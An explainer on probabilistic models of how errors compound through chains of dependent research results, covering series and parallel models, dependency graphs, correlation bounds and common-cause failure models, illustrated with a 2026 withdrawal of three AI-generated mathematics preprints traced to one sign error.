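# Probabilistic models of how errors compound through chains of dependent research results

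## Research results that rest on other results

Probabilistic models of compounding error estimate how much trust a research conclusion deserves when it rests on earlier results, which rest on others. A theorem uses older theorems, and an experiment relies on earlier measurements and on the theory behind its instruments. If each of those foundations has some chance of being wrong, the conclusion inherits part of that chance. How much it inherits depends on how many unchecked results lie underneath, how they connect, and whether their errors arise separately or from one source. Most of the mathematics is elementary probability, but it is usually hard to find out which results depend on which and how often a given kind of work goes wrong.

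### One sign error, three withdrawn papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used. Call the faulty paper A and the other two B and C:

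```
        A    (sign error)
       / \
      v   v
      B   C
```

A premise is an earlier result that a later one needs for support. A is a premise of both B and C. The drawing is a dependency graph, in which each result is a point and an arrow runs from each premise to every result that uses it. A result's dependency depth is the number of arrows in the longest chain leading to it. Counting only these three papers, A has depth 0 and B and C have depth 1. A later paper that used B would have depth 2.

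Real graphs are much deeper. An index of part of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), describes new proofs that certain optimization problems are hard even to approximate. These proofs rely on hardness results that other people established years ago. Paper A presumably has premises in the published literature too. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is an extreme case. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, calls it an effort that no human had fully understood.

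The models' other input is the per-step error rate, the probability that one new derivation or experiment is wrong even if all its premises are right. A "step" is all the new work behind a result, which may be fifty pages long, rather than a single line of algebra. The condition that the premises are right matters for the October case. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which is 0.4%. But the withdrawals trace back to one error, and B and C may have contained no mistake of their own, so the three papers count as only one faulty step, or 0.14%.

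Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model errs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. A Chinese report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists the changes as patched proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Counting each revision as a faulty step would raise the rate to 15 in 722, about 2%. But an outdated citation is hardly a faulty step, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The count also leaves out any errors that people didn't notice in the first few days. OpenAI warned in notes posted with the papers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

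"Unformalized" refers to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal proof, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%. Leech and colleagues give 42% with a complete certificate, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third. These figures probably differ partly because some papers have Lean code that doesn't prove the main theorem. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as coming with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. If each theorem stands for one paper, that leaves 252 papers out of 722, or 35%, which is close to Quanta's figure. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

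### What "wrong" can mean

OpenAI withdrew the papers because their proofs failed, but this did not show that any of the theorems were false. The distinction matters here because the models mostly track whether a result has support, and only indirectly whether it is true.

A claim is false when things are not as it describes. Xena gives the example of a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

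A claim is unsupported when the argument for it does not establish it, but an unsupported claim can still be true. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The initial proof had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed in an argument that grew past 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer had verified the proof by 10 November 2026. The theorem was already true in 2013, but it did not yet have an argument that others could rely on.

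Small gaps of this sort are common in human work. When the startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, or about two per affected paper. All were minor and correctable, and the theorem still held. Calculating a per-step error rate would also require the number of papers without errors, and a correctable error does not necessarily invalidate a paper's result.

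A valid derivation can also start from a false premise. Suppose someone believes that every odd number above 1 is prime. They can validly deduce that 13 is prime, which is true, and by the same reasoning that 15 is prime, which is false. Because the premise is false, the reasoning supports neither conclusion. Finding a false premise is therefore a reason to stop relying on the derivation, but not a reason to believe that its conclusion is false.

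In the October case, A was unsupported because its own argument had a fault. B and C look more like the prime-number example, because they relied on a construction in A that did not work as described, and their own reasoning may have been flawless. This difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to use the theorem in B, which is unsupported either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to repair it. If B has no fault of its own, correcting the construction in A restores B with little or no extra work. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company withdraws papers it cannot repair, so a withdrawal after one day shows only that no quick repair was available.

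### Checking the steps and testing the result

A referee who read B line by line on 6 October, taking the construction from A as given, could have approved the paper without making a mistake, and the paper would still have collapsed the next day. This kind of review is a step check, which examines how someone derived a result and takes the premises for granted. Most peer review works this way because nobody can re-derive the literature every time a paper cites it. A step check can lower the chance that the new work is faulty, but it leaves the premises as doubtful as they were.

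A result test gives evidence about a result without relying on its premises. In the sciences, the plainest example is a direct replication, where another team repeats the experiment to see whether the effect appears. In mathematics, Helfgott's theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes can be tested on individual numbers, such as 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. A single counterexample would have refuted the theorem, whatever the 500 pages contained. A long run of successes gives some support but can't prove the theorem, because infinitely many numbers remain untested.

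Counterexamples are less vulnerable to errors in earlier results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the OpenAI release, about 21%. If a counterexample is an explicit object of manageable size, a mathematician can check directly whether it breaks the conjecture, regardless of how the model found it or which earlier papers it used. This advantage is smaller for some counterexamples, which need a long proof that they work.

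A successful result test does not repair the derivation. If someone found direct evidence that the theorem in C is true, C's published proof would still be broken, and any later paper that borrowed a technique from that proof would still be at risk of error.

Complete Lean proofs do not fit neatly on either side. They check steps, but they also cover the earlier theorems that those steps rely on. Unless the code assumes an earlier theorem, it has to contain or import a proof of that theorem, which the computer checks too. Very little then remains to take on trust. Readers still have to trust Lean itself, which has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, and, more importantly, that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. One paper in the release reports a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in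 its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the check is sound but covers less than the paper's title suggests.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena blog reported that in many cases people had still not done the necessary tests systematically, but added that there was no reason to expect failures. Reading the statement can be a large job. In Axiom's version of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions alone take around 5,600 lines, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepted the proof, because a garbled definition would probably have made the theorem false, and Lean does not accept proofs of false statements unless Lean itself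 has a fault.

### The probability that the models use

The conditional probability P(X | Y) is the probability of X given that Y holds, and it equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y). In the October figures, for example, about 55% of the 722 papers, or roughly 397, came without Lean code, and all three withdrawn papers were among them. Withdrawn papers made up 3/722, or 0.4%, of the whole release, and about 3/397, or 0.8%, of the papers without Lean code. P(X | Y) can differ from P(Y | X), and here the share of withdrawn papers that had no Lean code was 100%. The per-step error rate is also a conditional probability, because it is the probability of an error given that all the premises are right.

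Two events are independent if learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both occur is then the product of their individual probabilities. For example, if two papers from unrelated fields each have a 10% chance of being unsupported, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are unsupported is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The simplest models of compounding error apply the same multiplication along a chain of premises.

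Correlation measures how far two events depart from independence. For two events that each have probability p, and that occur together with probability q, it is

(q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

A correlation of 0 means the events are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always occur together. Suppose again that B and C each have a 10% chance of being unsupported. If the construction in A is the only thing that can go wrong with either, they fail together 10% of the time and never separately, so q = 0.1 and the correlation is 1. If each can also fail for separate reasons, q might be 0.05, which gives a correlation of (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. A double failure is then five times as likely as it would be under independence. Shared premises are a common source of such correlation.

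The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, 50% is 1 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9.

Odds are convenient because new evidence acts on them by multiplication. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it times this ratio. Suppose someone wants to know whether the withdrawals are evidence that Lean code keeps out errors like the one in A. Compare two simple possibilities:

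- Papers with Lean code never contain such errors. A faulty paper is then certain to be one without Lean code.
- Lean code makes no difference. A faulty paper then has a 55% chance of being one without Lean code, because 55% of all the papers are.

Paper A had no Lean code, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first possibility is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Someone who began at even odds should move to 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 65%. This is weak evidence, and the way Lean works is a much better reason to trust it than one day's withdrawals. B and C were withdrawn because A was, so their withdrawals add almost no evidence. Counting all three as independent would wrongly give a combined ratio of about 1.8³, or 6, and a probability of 86%.

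## When a conclusion needs every premise to hold

Papers B and C failed in October because each needed a construction from paper A and contained nothing that could replace it. The series model treats every premise as irreplaceable, so a conclusion has support only if all of its premises hold. The name comes from engineering, where a system of components in series works only if every component works.

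### Multiplying along the chain

Take a chain of two steps. The probability that both are sound is the probability that the first is sound times the probability that the second is sound given that the first is. With a per-step error rate of 5%, that is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Every further step multiplies the result by another 0.95. For N steps with error rate ε, the probability R that the conclusion has support is

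R = (1 − ε)^N ≈ exp(−εN),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The approximation works because 1 − ε is very close to exp(−ε) when ε is small.

Suppose that a conclusion follows with certainty from 20 premises, each with a 95% chance of holding, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one premise is probably false even though each is likely to hold on its own. If each premise has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all 20 hold rises to about 82%.

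The quantity εN is the expected number of faulty steps. When it equals one, R is about 0.37, whether the chain has 20 steps at 5% or 1,000 steps at 0.1%. If the steps have different error rates, the sum of those rates replaces εN. R falls to one half after about 0.69/ε steps, which is 14 steps at 5% and 69 steps at 1%. The October release gave two crude rates, one faulty step in 722 papers and 15 in 722. R would fall to one half after about 500 steps at the first rate and about 33 at the second. Whether a patched proof counts as a faulty step therefore changes this chain length by a factor of 15.

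Dependency depth does not appear in the formula. A result at the end of a 20-step chain and a result that draws directly on 19 separate premises both need 20 sound pieces of work, so with a 5% error rate per piece, each has a 0.36 probability of having all the sound work it needs. Deep results are riskier in this model only because they usually depend on more work.

Multiplying per-step success rates along a single chain does not require the errors to be independent. Each step's error rate is already conditional on its premises being right, and in a single chain those premises include every earlier step. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves more generally that if each step fails with probability at most ε given that all earlier steps succeeded, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. But people seldom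 know this conditional rate. They usually know the overall error rate, which is the share of all steps that turned out faulty, whether or not the earlier steps were right. Multiplying success rates based on overall error rates is correct only if the errors are independent.

### Bounds without independence

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, pictures two premises as broken matches in a matchbox of length 1. Each match's length is the probability of its premise, here 0.9 and 0.8, and their overlap is the probability that both premises hold. The matches have a combined length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit in the box, and they cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the premises were independent, the overlap would be 0.72.

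For n premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which bear the names of the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents working together, shows that each bound is attainable, so narrowing the range requires information about how the errors relate to each other.

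With five premises at 0.95, R can range from 0.75 to 0.95. Among 100 conclusions that each rest on five premises of their own, the first premise is false in 5 cases, the second in 5, and so on, for a total of 25 false premises. These undermine 25 conclusions if each falls under a different one, but only 5 if they all fall under the same 5 conclusions. If errors are independent, some conclusions have more than one false premise, so about 23 lose their support and R is 0.77.

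| Premises | Worst case | Independent errors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 20 at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

When the expected number of errors is small, the probability that every premise holds is close to the worst case if errors are independent, because rare independent errors seldom coincide. With 20 premises that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the worst-case probability is zero, and the bounds are almost uninformative.

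The lower bound also applies to the probability that the conclusion is true. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This is because a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The logician Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning on this theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits first to Patrick Suppes.

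If five premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties sum to 0.25, so a conclusion that validly follows from them is at least 75% probable. Edgington uses a lottery with a million tickets to show that a conclusion can be false even when every premise is nearly certain. "Ticket 1 won't win" is nearly certain, and so is the same statement about every other ticket, but together they entail that no ticket will win. Each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, and a million of these add up to 1.

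Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that if a conclusion needs every premise and each has uncertainty ε, only about 1/ε premises can be used before nothing is guaranteed about the conclusion. At 5% uncertainty, that is 20 premises. The alternative is redundancy, where the conclusion can still hold if some premises are false. In their example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people their party, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 say they are Democrats, the conclusion "all 1,000 are Democrats" needs every report to be right and has no guaranteed minimum probability above zero. "More than 900 are Democrats" fails only if at least 100 reports are wrong. Since 20 are wrong on average, this can happen at most a fifth of the time, however the errors are correlated, so the weaker conclusion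 is at least 80% probable.

The main limit of the series model is its assumption that a conclusion needs every premise to hold. This fits a proof, where every lemma must hold, much better than a survey or a meta-analysis. The model also overstates the risk when it counts citations that a paper doesn't need. Adams and Levine handled both problems by giving each premise a weight. A premise the conclusion needs gets weight 1, and an irrelevant one gets weight 0. If the conclusion fails only when two premises are both false, each gets weight ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises whose uncertainties sum to 9/11. One premise is irrelevant, and the conclusion needs only one of two others, so the weights lower the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty from 9/11 to 3/11.

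### What correlated errors do to a chain

Real errors tend to cluster, because a careless team makes several or a hard problem causes repeated mistakes. If overall error rates are fixed, clustering means that fewer chains break. A chain loses its support with the first fault, so further faults in it do no more harm and leave fewer to break other chains.

Suppose half of all research groups make errors in 1% of their steps and the other half in 9%, for an overall rate of 5%. Each group builds its own chains of 20 steps. The careful groups' chains hold with probability 0.82 and the careless groups' chains with probability 0.15, so the average is 0.48. If every step in every chain instead had an independent 5% chance of error, the probability would be only 0.36. A reader who knows which kind of group produced a chain should use that group's figure instead of the average.

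Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability that two steps both hold equals the product of their separate probabilities plus the covariance of their errors. This covariance is the probability that both errors occur minus the product of the two error probabilities. In the same researchers' experiment with 18,000 two-agent tasks, when two copies of the same AI model worked in sequence and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. At the 61% success rate that they report for agents sharing a model, both agents would succeed in 37% of tasks if their errors were independent, but the measured overlap implies about 59%.

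Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, a preprint on how reliably AI agents complete long tasks, derive the opposite in an appendix. They assume that a task has T steps, that each step fails with probability ε, and that every pair of failures has the same positive covariance, which they write as ρε². (Their ρ is therefore not a correlation coefficient, and it can be larger than 1.) From this they derive an upper bound on the probability that every step succeeds:

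P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

The claimed upper bound is false even for a chain of two steps, so it doesn't show that positive correlation makes long chains fail much faster than independence predicts. If each step fails with probability 0.1 and the covariance between the failures is 0.05, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.06. Each step then fails alone with probability 0.04, so both succeed with probability 1 − 0.06 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.86. This is above the claimed bound of exp(−0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 0.78.

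With the example's error rates, the bound fails for any correlation above about 0.05. In longer chains, the gap between the bound and the true probability becomes very large. If 20 steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95, while the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.00004.

Khanal and colleagues make a mistake late in their derivation. They correctly show that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but then conclude that complete success becomes less likely, which does not follow. The average number of failures stays the same, so a larger variance means more tasks with many failures and allows more tasks with none. A standard inequality caps the probability of zero failures at the variance divided by the sum of the variance and the squared mean. In the two-step example, this cap rises from 0.82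 under independence to 0.875 with the covariance of 0.05, the opposite direction from their conclusion. In the preprint's discussion section, they go further and claim that the failure probability grows at least in proportion to exp(ρT), which cannot be true for long tasks because a probability never exceeds 1.

None of this casts doubt on the preprint's experiments. If agents do fail on long tasks more often than the independent model predicts, the reason may be that their error rate rises as the task goes on, even when every earlier step has succeeded. Positive correlation does not explain the extra failures.

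In a chain of three or more steps, a positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee that the chain is more likely to hold than if the steps were independent. Li constructs two cases in which three steps each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chain fails with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, compared with 0.875 under independence. In the second case exactly one step fails 69% of the time, so the faults are spread out in a way that you can't tell from the pairwise correlations.

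A condition called association does guarantee the benefit. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) call steps associated if the covariance is at least zero for every pair of scores that never go down when a failed step becomes a sound one. Examples of such scores are "the number of sound steps" and "whether the first three are all sound". The paper proves that associated steps are at least as likely to all hold as independent steps with the same individual probabilities. With only two steps, a non-negative covariance between them is enough. The research groups above meet the condition because a more careful group makes each of its steps more likely to be sound, but Li's second case does not.

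Clustered errors help only in the series model, where a conclusion needs every premise to hold. If a conclusion has several lines of support and needs only one, clustered errors are a danger because they can make all the lines fail together.

### A premise used twice counts once

Suppose that someone writes a fourth paper, D, that uses the results of both B and C:

```
        A
       / \
      v   v
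      B   C
       \ /
        v
        D
```

With an error rate of 5%, D has support with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81, because the steps in all four papers must be sound. Calculating the probability one paper at a time can give the wrong answer. B needs two sound steps, its own and A's, so it has support with probability 0.95², or 0.90, and the same goes for C. Multiplying these two probabilities together and then by 0.95 for D's own step gives 0.95⁵, or 0.77, which is too low because it counts the risk of an error in A twice.

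The error is treating the support for B and the support for C as independent when both depend on A. If A is sound, it is sound for both. The N in the series model is therefore the number of distinct steps beneath a conclusion, and finding it requires tracing the graph and counting each step once. Adams's theorem also counts each premise once, because its sum runs over a set of premises.

In one small diamond the difference is modest. If ten diamonds are stacked, with each D serving as the top of the next, the final result rests on 31 distinct papers. Counting a paper again for every route that reaches it gives 4,093, because the number of routes back to A doubles with every diamond. At an error rate of 1%, the correct probability of support is 0.73, while counting by routes gives a number that is zero to 17 decimal places. Mathematics reuses its central theorems constantly, so counting routes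 instead of papers would make nearly all of it look unsupported.

### Right despite a false premise

A natural objection to all these gloomy products is that an unsupported conclusion can still be true, and the model can take this into account. Either every premise holds, in which case a valid conclusion is true, or at least one fails, in which case the conclusion may still happen to be true. Adding the two cases gives

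P(true) = R + (1 − R)b,

where b is the probability that the conclusion is right anyway, given that its support has failed.

For the 20 premises at 0.95, R is 0.36. If b is 0.5, the conclusion is true with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.68. If b is 0.1, the probability is 0.42. With premises at 0.99, the choice of b matters much less, since the same two values give 0.91 and 0.84. Setting b to 0 gives the series model's result.

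The value of b depends on the kind of claim. Someone who reasons from the false premise that every odd number above 1 is prime will be right about half the time when they call an odd number below 100 prime, because 24 of the 49 candidates are. Around one million, they will be right only about one time in seven. In empirical work, a claim that a drug raises blood pressure instead of lowering it might be right by luck half the time, but a claim that the drug raises it by 7.3 units, give or take 0.1, will rarely be right by luck.

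In mathematics b can be high, because people usually try to prove statements they already have reason to believe, and faulty proofs of true theorems are common. Setting b equal to one's belief before seeing the argument would still be a mistake. If a result drew attention because it was surprising, and its support turns out to be broken, the fault may have produced the surprising result, and b should be lower.

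The b in the formula also applies to the whole chain, so it can be larger than the chance that a single result is true by luck. Suppose that each of the 20 results in a chain has a 10% chance of being true when its own derivation is faulty or its premise is false, and that each step needs only the previous result to be true. A result that is true by luck then gives the next step a true premise, despite the earlier error. The final conclusion is true with probability 0.70, compared with 0.42 if b is set to 0.1 for the whole chain. The objection is therefore a serious one when intermediate results are plausible in their own right.

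A conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false, but this is less help to anyone who needs to rely on the argument, because a reader who knows only that a premise is false can't tell whether the conclusion happens to be true anyway.

### Which step to improve

Making one step perfectly reliable fixes exactly the cases in which only that step failed. We can therefore compare steps by how often each one fails while all the others hold.

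If errors are independent, the weakest step matters most. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) gives a formal version of this, in which the less reliable of two components in a series system is always at least as important as the other on an information-based measure. Suppose a chain has five steps, four with a 99% chance of being sound and one with 80%, so that R, the chance that all five are sound, is 0.768. Raising the weak step by one percentage point gives 0.778, and raising a strong one by a point gives 0.776. The gain per point is nearly the same, but the weak step is the better target because it has far more room to improve. Halving its error rate raises R to 0.86, while halving a strong step's error rate raises it only to 0.77.

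Li proves that splitting a fixed total of error equally among the steps gives the highest guaranteed probability that the chain holds, provided each step's error rate is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The advantage is slight when errors are rare. A chain of two steps with 5% error each holds with probability 0.9025, compared with 0.9009 if one step has 1% error and the other 9%. It usually makes more sense to work wherever an hour of effort removes the most error than to aim for equal rates.

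Correlation changes the ranking, because a step that usually fails alongside another is rarely the only one to fail. In the two-step example with a covariance of 0.05, perfecting one step prevents failure in 4% of cases, compared with 9% under independence. If two steps always fail together, fixing only one achieves nothing, and the effort should go to whatever makes them both fail.

In a long chain of equally reliable steps, making one step certain raises R only slightly. With 20 steps at 0.95, R goes from 0.36 to 0.38. Testing an intermediate result directly can help far more. Suppose that a replication makes the fifteenth result 99% certain, and that the remaining five steps depend only on that result being true. The reliability of the first 15 steps then no longer matters, and the final conclusion is supported with probability 0.99 × 0.95^5, or 0.77.

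## When agreeing results share a hidden premise

A replication protects a long chain because it gives one of the chain's results a second line of support. The parallel model covers such arrangements in general. A conclusion has support if at least one of several lines holds, and loses it only if every line fails. If there are n independent lines and each fails with probability q, then

P(all fail) = qⁿ.

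With q = 0.1, two lines fail together 1% of the time, three lines 0.1%, and five lines 0.001%. In a series model with the same five parts, the conclusion loses its support 41% of the time.

The independence assumption matters much more in a parallel model than in a series model with rare errors, where it gives an answer close to the worst case. The worst case in a parallel model is that all the lines fail on the same occasions. If each of five lines fails 10% of the time, all five then fail together 10% of the time, compared with 0.001% if they are independent. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore understate the chance of joint failure by a factor of 10,000.

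Most research arguments combine the two models. Suppose archaeologists want to show that a drought drove people out of a settlement. They date the abandonment by radiocarbon, which takes three steps, and by pottery styles, which takes five. A final step connects the date to a drought.

```
radiocarbon:  o → o → o ──────────┐
                                  ├→ drought step → conclusion
pottery:      o → o → o → o → o ──┘
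```

With a 5% error rate per step, the radiocarbon line of evidence holds with probability 0.86 and the pottery line with probability 0.77. Both fail with probability 0.14 × 0.23, or 0.03, so the date has support with probability 0.97. Multiplying by 0.95 for the drought step gives 0.92. Most of the remaining risk is in the drought step, which has no alternative. A third dating method as good as the pottery would raise the total only to 0.94, and no number of dating methods could raise it above 0.95.

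Now suppose that both lines start from the same judgement about which soil layer people last lived on. Both lines fail if that judgement is wrong, so it counts once, as a separate factor of 0.95, instead of once in each line. The probability that the conclusion has support is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.0975 × 0.1855) × 0.95, or 0.89. If nobody wrote the judgement down as a premise, anyone who did the calculation would still get 0.92.

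### Failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, which are supposed to fail independently but sometimes fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. In practice, engineers reserve the term for shared causes that don't appear in their logic diagram of the plant. In research, it is likewise useful to put known shared premises in the dependency graph and use a common-cause model for any that are missing from it.

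The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest such model, the beta-factor model, in the 1970s. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988), in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, later wrote a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the IAEA adopted its framework. The beta-factor model divides each component's failure probability q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that disable one component independently of the others. For n lines of support this gives

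P(all fail) = βq + (1 − βq) × ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term does not depend on n, so adding lines cannot bring the total below βq. If q = 0.1 and a tenth of failures are shared, βq is 0.01.

| Lines | All fail, independent | All fail, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

A second line is still well worth having because it cuts the risk from 10% to about 2%. After the third, more lines reduce it very little. Halving β would lower the floor to 0.5%, which adding lines cannot do.

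The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables everything. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible model in 1967, in which shocks arrive at random times and each kind of shock destroys a particular set of components. With two components there are three kinds: shocks that destroy only the first, at rate λ₁, only the second, at rate λ₂, and both, at rate λ₁₂. The probability that the first survives to time t₁ and the second to time t₂ is

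exp(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂ − λ₁₂ max(t₁, t₂)).

The last term contains the later of the two times because a shock that destroys both components cannot occur before then if each is to survive to its required time. If every shared shock hits all components, the model becomes very close to the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of shocks hitting any one component that are shared.

In research, a fault often affects only some of the studies, so it matters that a model can let shocks hit some components and spare others. Suppose that five laboratories test a claim with an antibody, a protein that sticks to the molecule they want to detect. Each batch of antibody has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty batch ruins every study that uses it. Each laboratory also has a 5% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. If all five use the same batch, they all fail 5% of the time, and doubling the number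 of laboratories would barely lower that rate. If three use one batch and two use another, they all fail only 0.26% of the time, about a nineteenth as often.

### Where engineers get β, and why researchers can't

Engineers estimate the shared fraction by counting. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC describes the alpha-factor model, which has largely taken over from the beta-factor model in the agency's own work. For a group of m similar components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them failed together. Suppose that a plant has groups of three pumps and records 100 failure events, of which 95 involved one pump, 3 involved two and 2 involved all three. If each pump fails with probability 0.1, the handbook's formula, for pumps tested at staggered times, gives

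(0.95 × 0.1)³ + 1.5 × (0.95 × 0.1) × (0.03 × 0.1) + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0033

as the probability that all three fail. Independence would give 0.001. The two triple failures, out of 100 events, account for about 60% of the risk.

The counts come from a database at Idaho National Laboratory. Staff search the reports that plants file on incidents and equipment failures and classify each event, according to NRC guidance on the database. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, 69 of them complete failures. For one class of failures of motor-driven pumps in groups of two, about 1.1% of failure events disable both pumps. The figure is 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris, so even this well-documented fraction varies with the kind of fault.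 The estimates are also getting harder to make because common-cause events fell from about 33 a year at the start of the period to about 3 a year at the end, which leaves less data.

Research has no comparable records. Estimating β for a field would require a list of groups of studies meant to support the same claim independently, a verdict on each study, and the cause of each failure. Lists of retractions come closest, but they record papers individually and omit faults that nobody has noticed. The NRC handbook suggests the beta-factor model for cases where information about common causes is limited, as it is in research. But β is then a judgement, so it is sensible to try several values and check whether the conclusion holds.

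### The ceiling on agreement

The same reasoning applies to likelihood ratios. Suppose that k studies all come out positive, and assume for now that a study always comes out positive if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there are two ways to get k positive results. With probability s, a shared flaw makes every study positive. Otherwise each study has to be a false positive separately, with probability f each. The likelihood ratio is therefore

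1 / (s + (1 − s)fᵏ).

As the number of agreeing results k grows, fᵏ approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1/s. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw (s = 0.05) and a 20% false-positive rate (f = 0.2), the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20.

| Positive studies | Ratio if independent | Ratio with s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 20.0 |

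Five independent positive studies would raise a claim's probability from 10% to 99.7%. With the possible flaw, five positive studies would raise it only to 69%, and a hundred more would leave it there.

Of 10,000 claims of this kind, 1,000 are true, 450 are false and have a shared flaw, and 8,550 are false without one. After five positive studies, all 1,000 true claims remain, along with all 450 flawed ones and only about 3 of the other false ones. Coincidence is almost eliminated as an explanation, but the ratio of true claims to flawed ones is still 1,000 to 450, because both a true claim and a shared flaw lead to unanimous agreement.

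A test that does not use the suspect premise can separate true claims from flawed ones. Suppose it has the same 20% false-positive rate. All 1,000 true claims pass, but only about 90 of the 450 flawed ones do, so the probability that a passing claim is true rises from 69% to 92%. A sixth study that relied on the premise would have raised it by about 0.1 percentage points. Extra judges don't help either if they all rely on the same evidence. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents read from one shared feed, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under both majority voting and review by a judge with access to the original material.

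Even a tiny s can matter when someone relies on very small error probabilities. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give an example from cryptography, where programs often have to check whether a large number is prime. Each round of one common test wrongly passes a non-prime number with probability at most 1/4, so the probability that it passes 64 rounds should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray error in the computer's memory could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of such an error at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month in ordinary memory. From about the 21st round on, that error is the larger risk, and further rounds are nearly useless. Memory that detects and corrects errors would help far more, because it reduces s.

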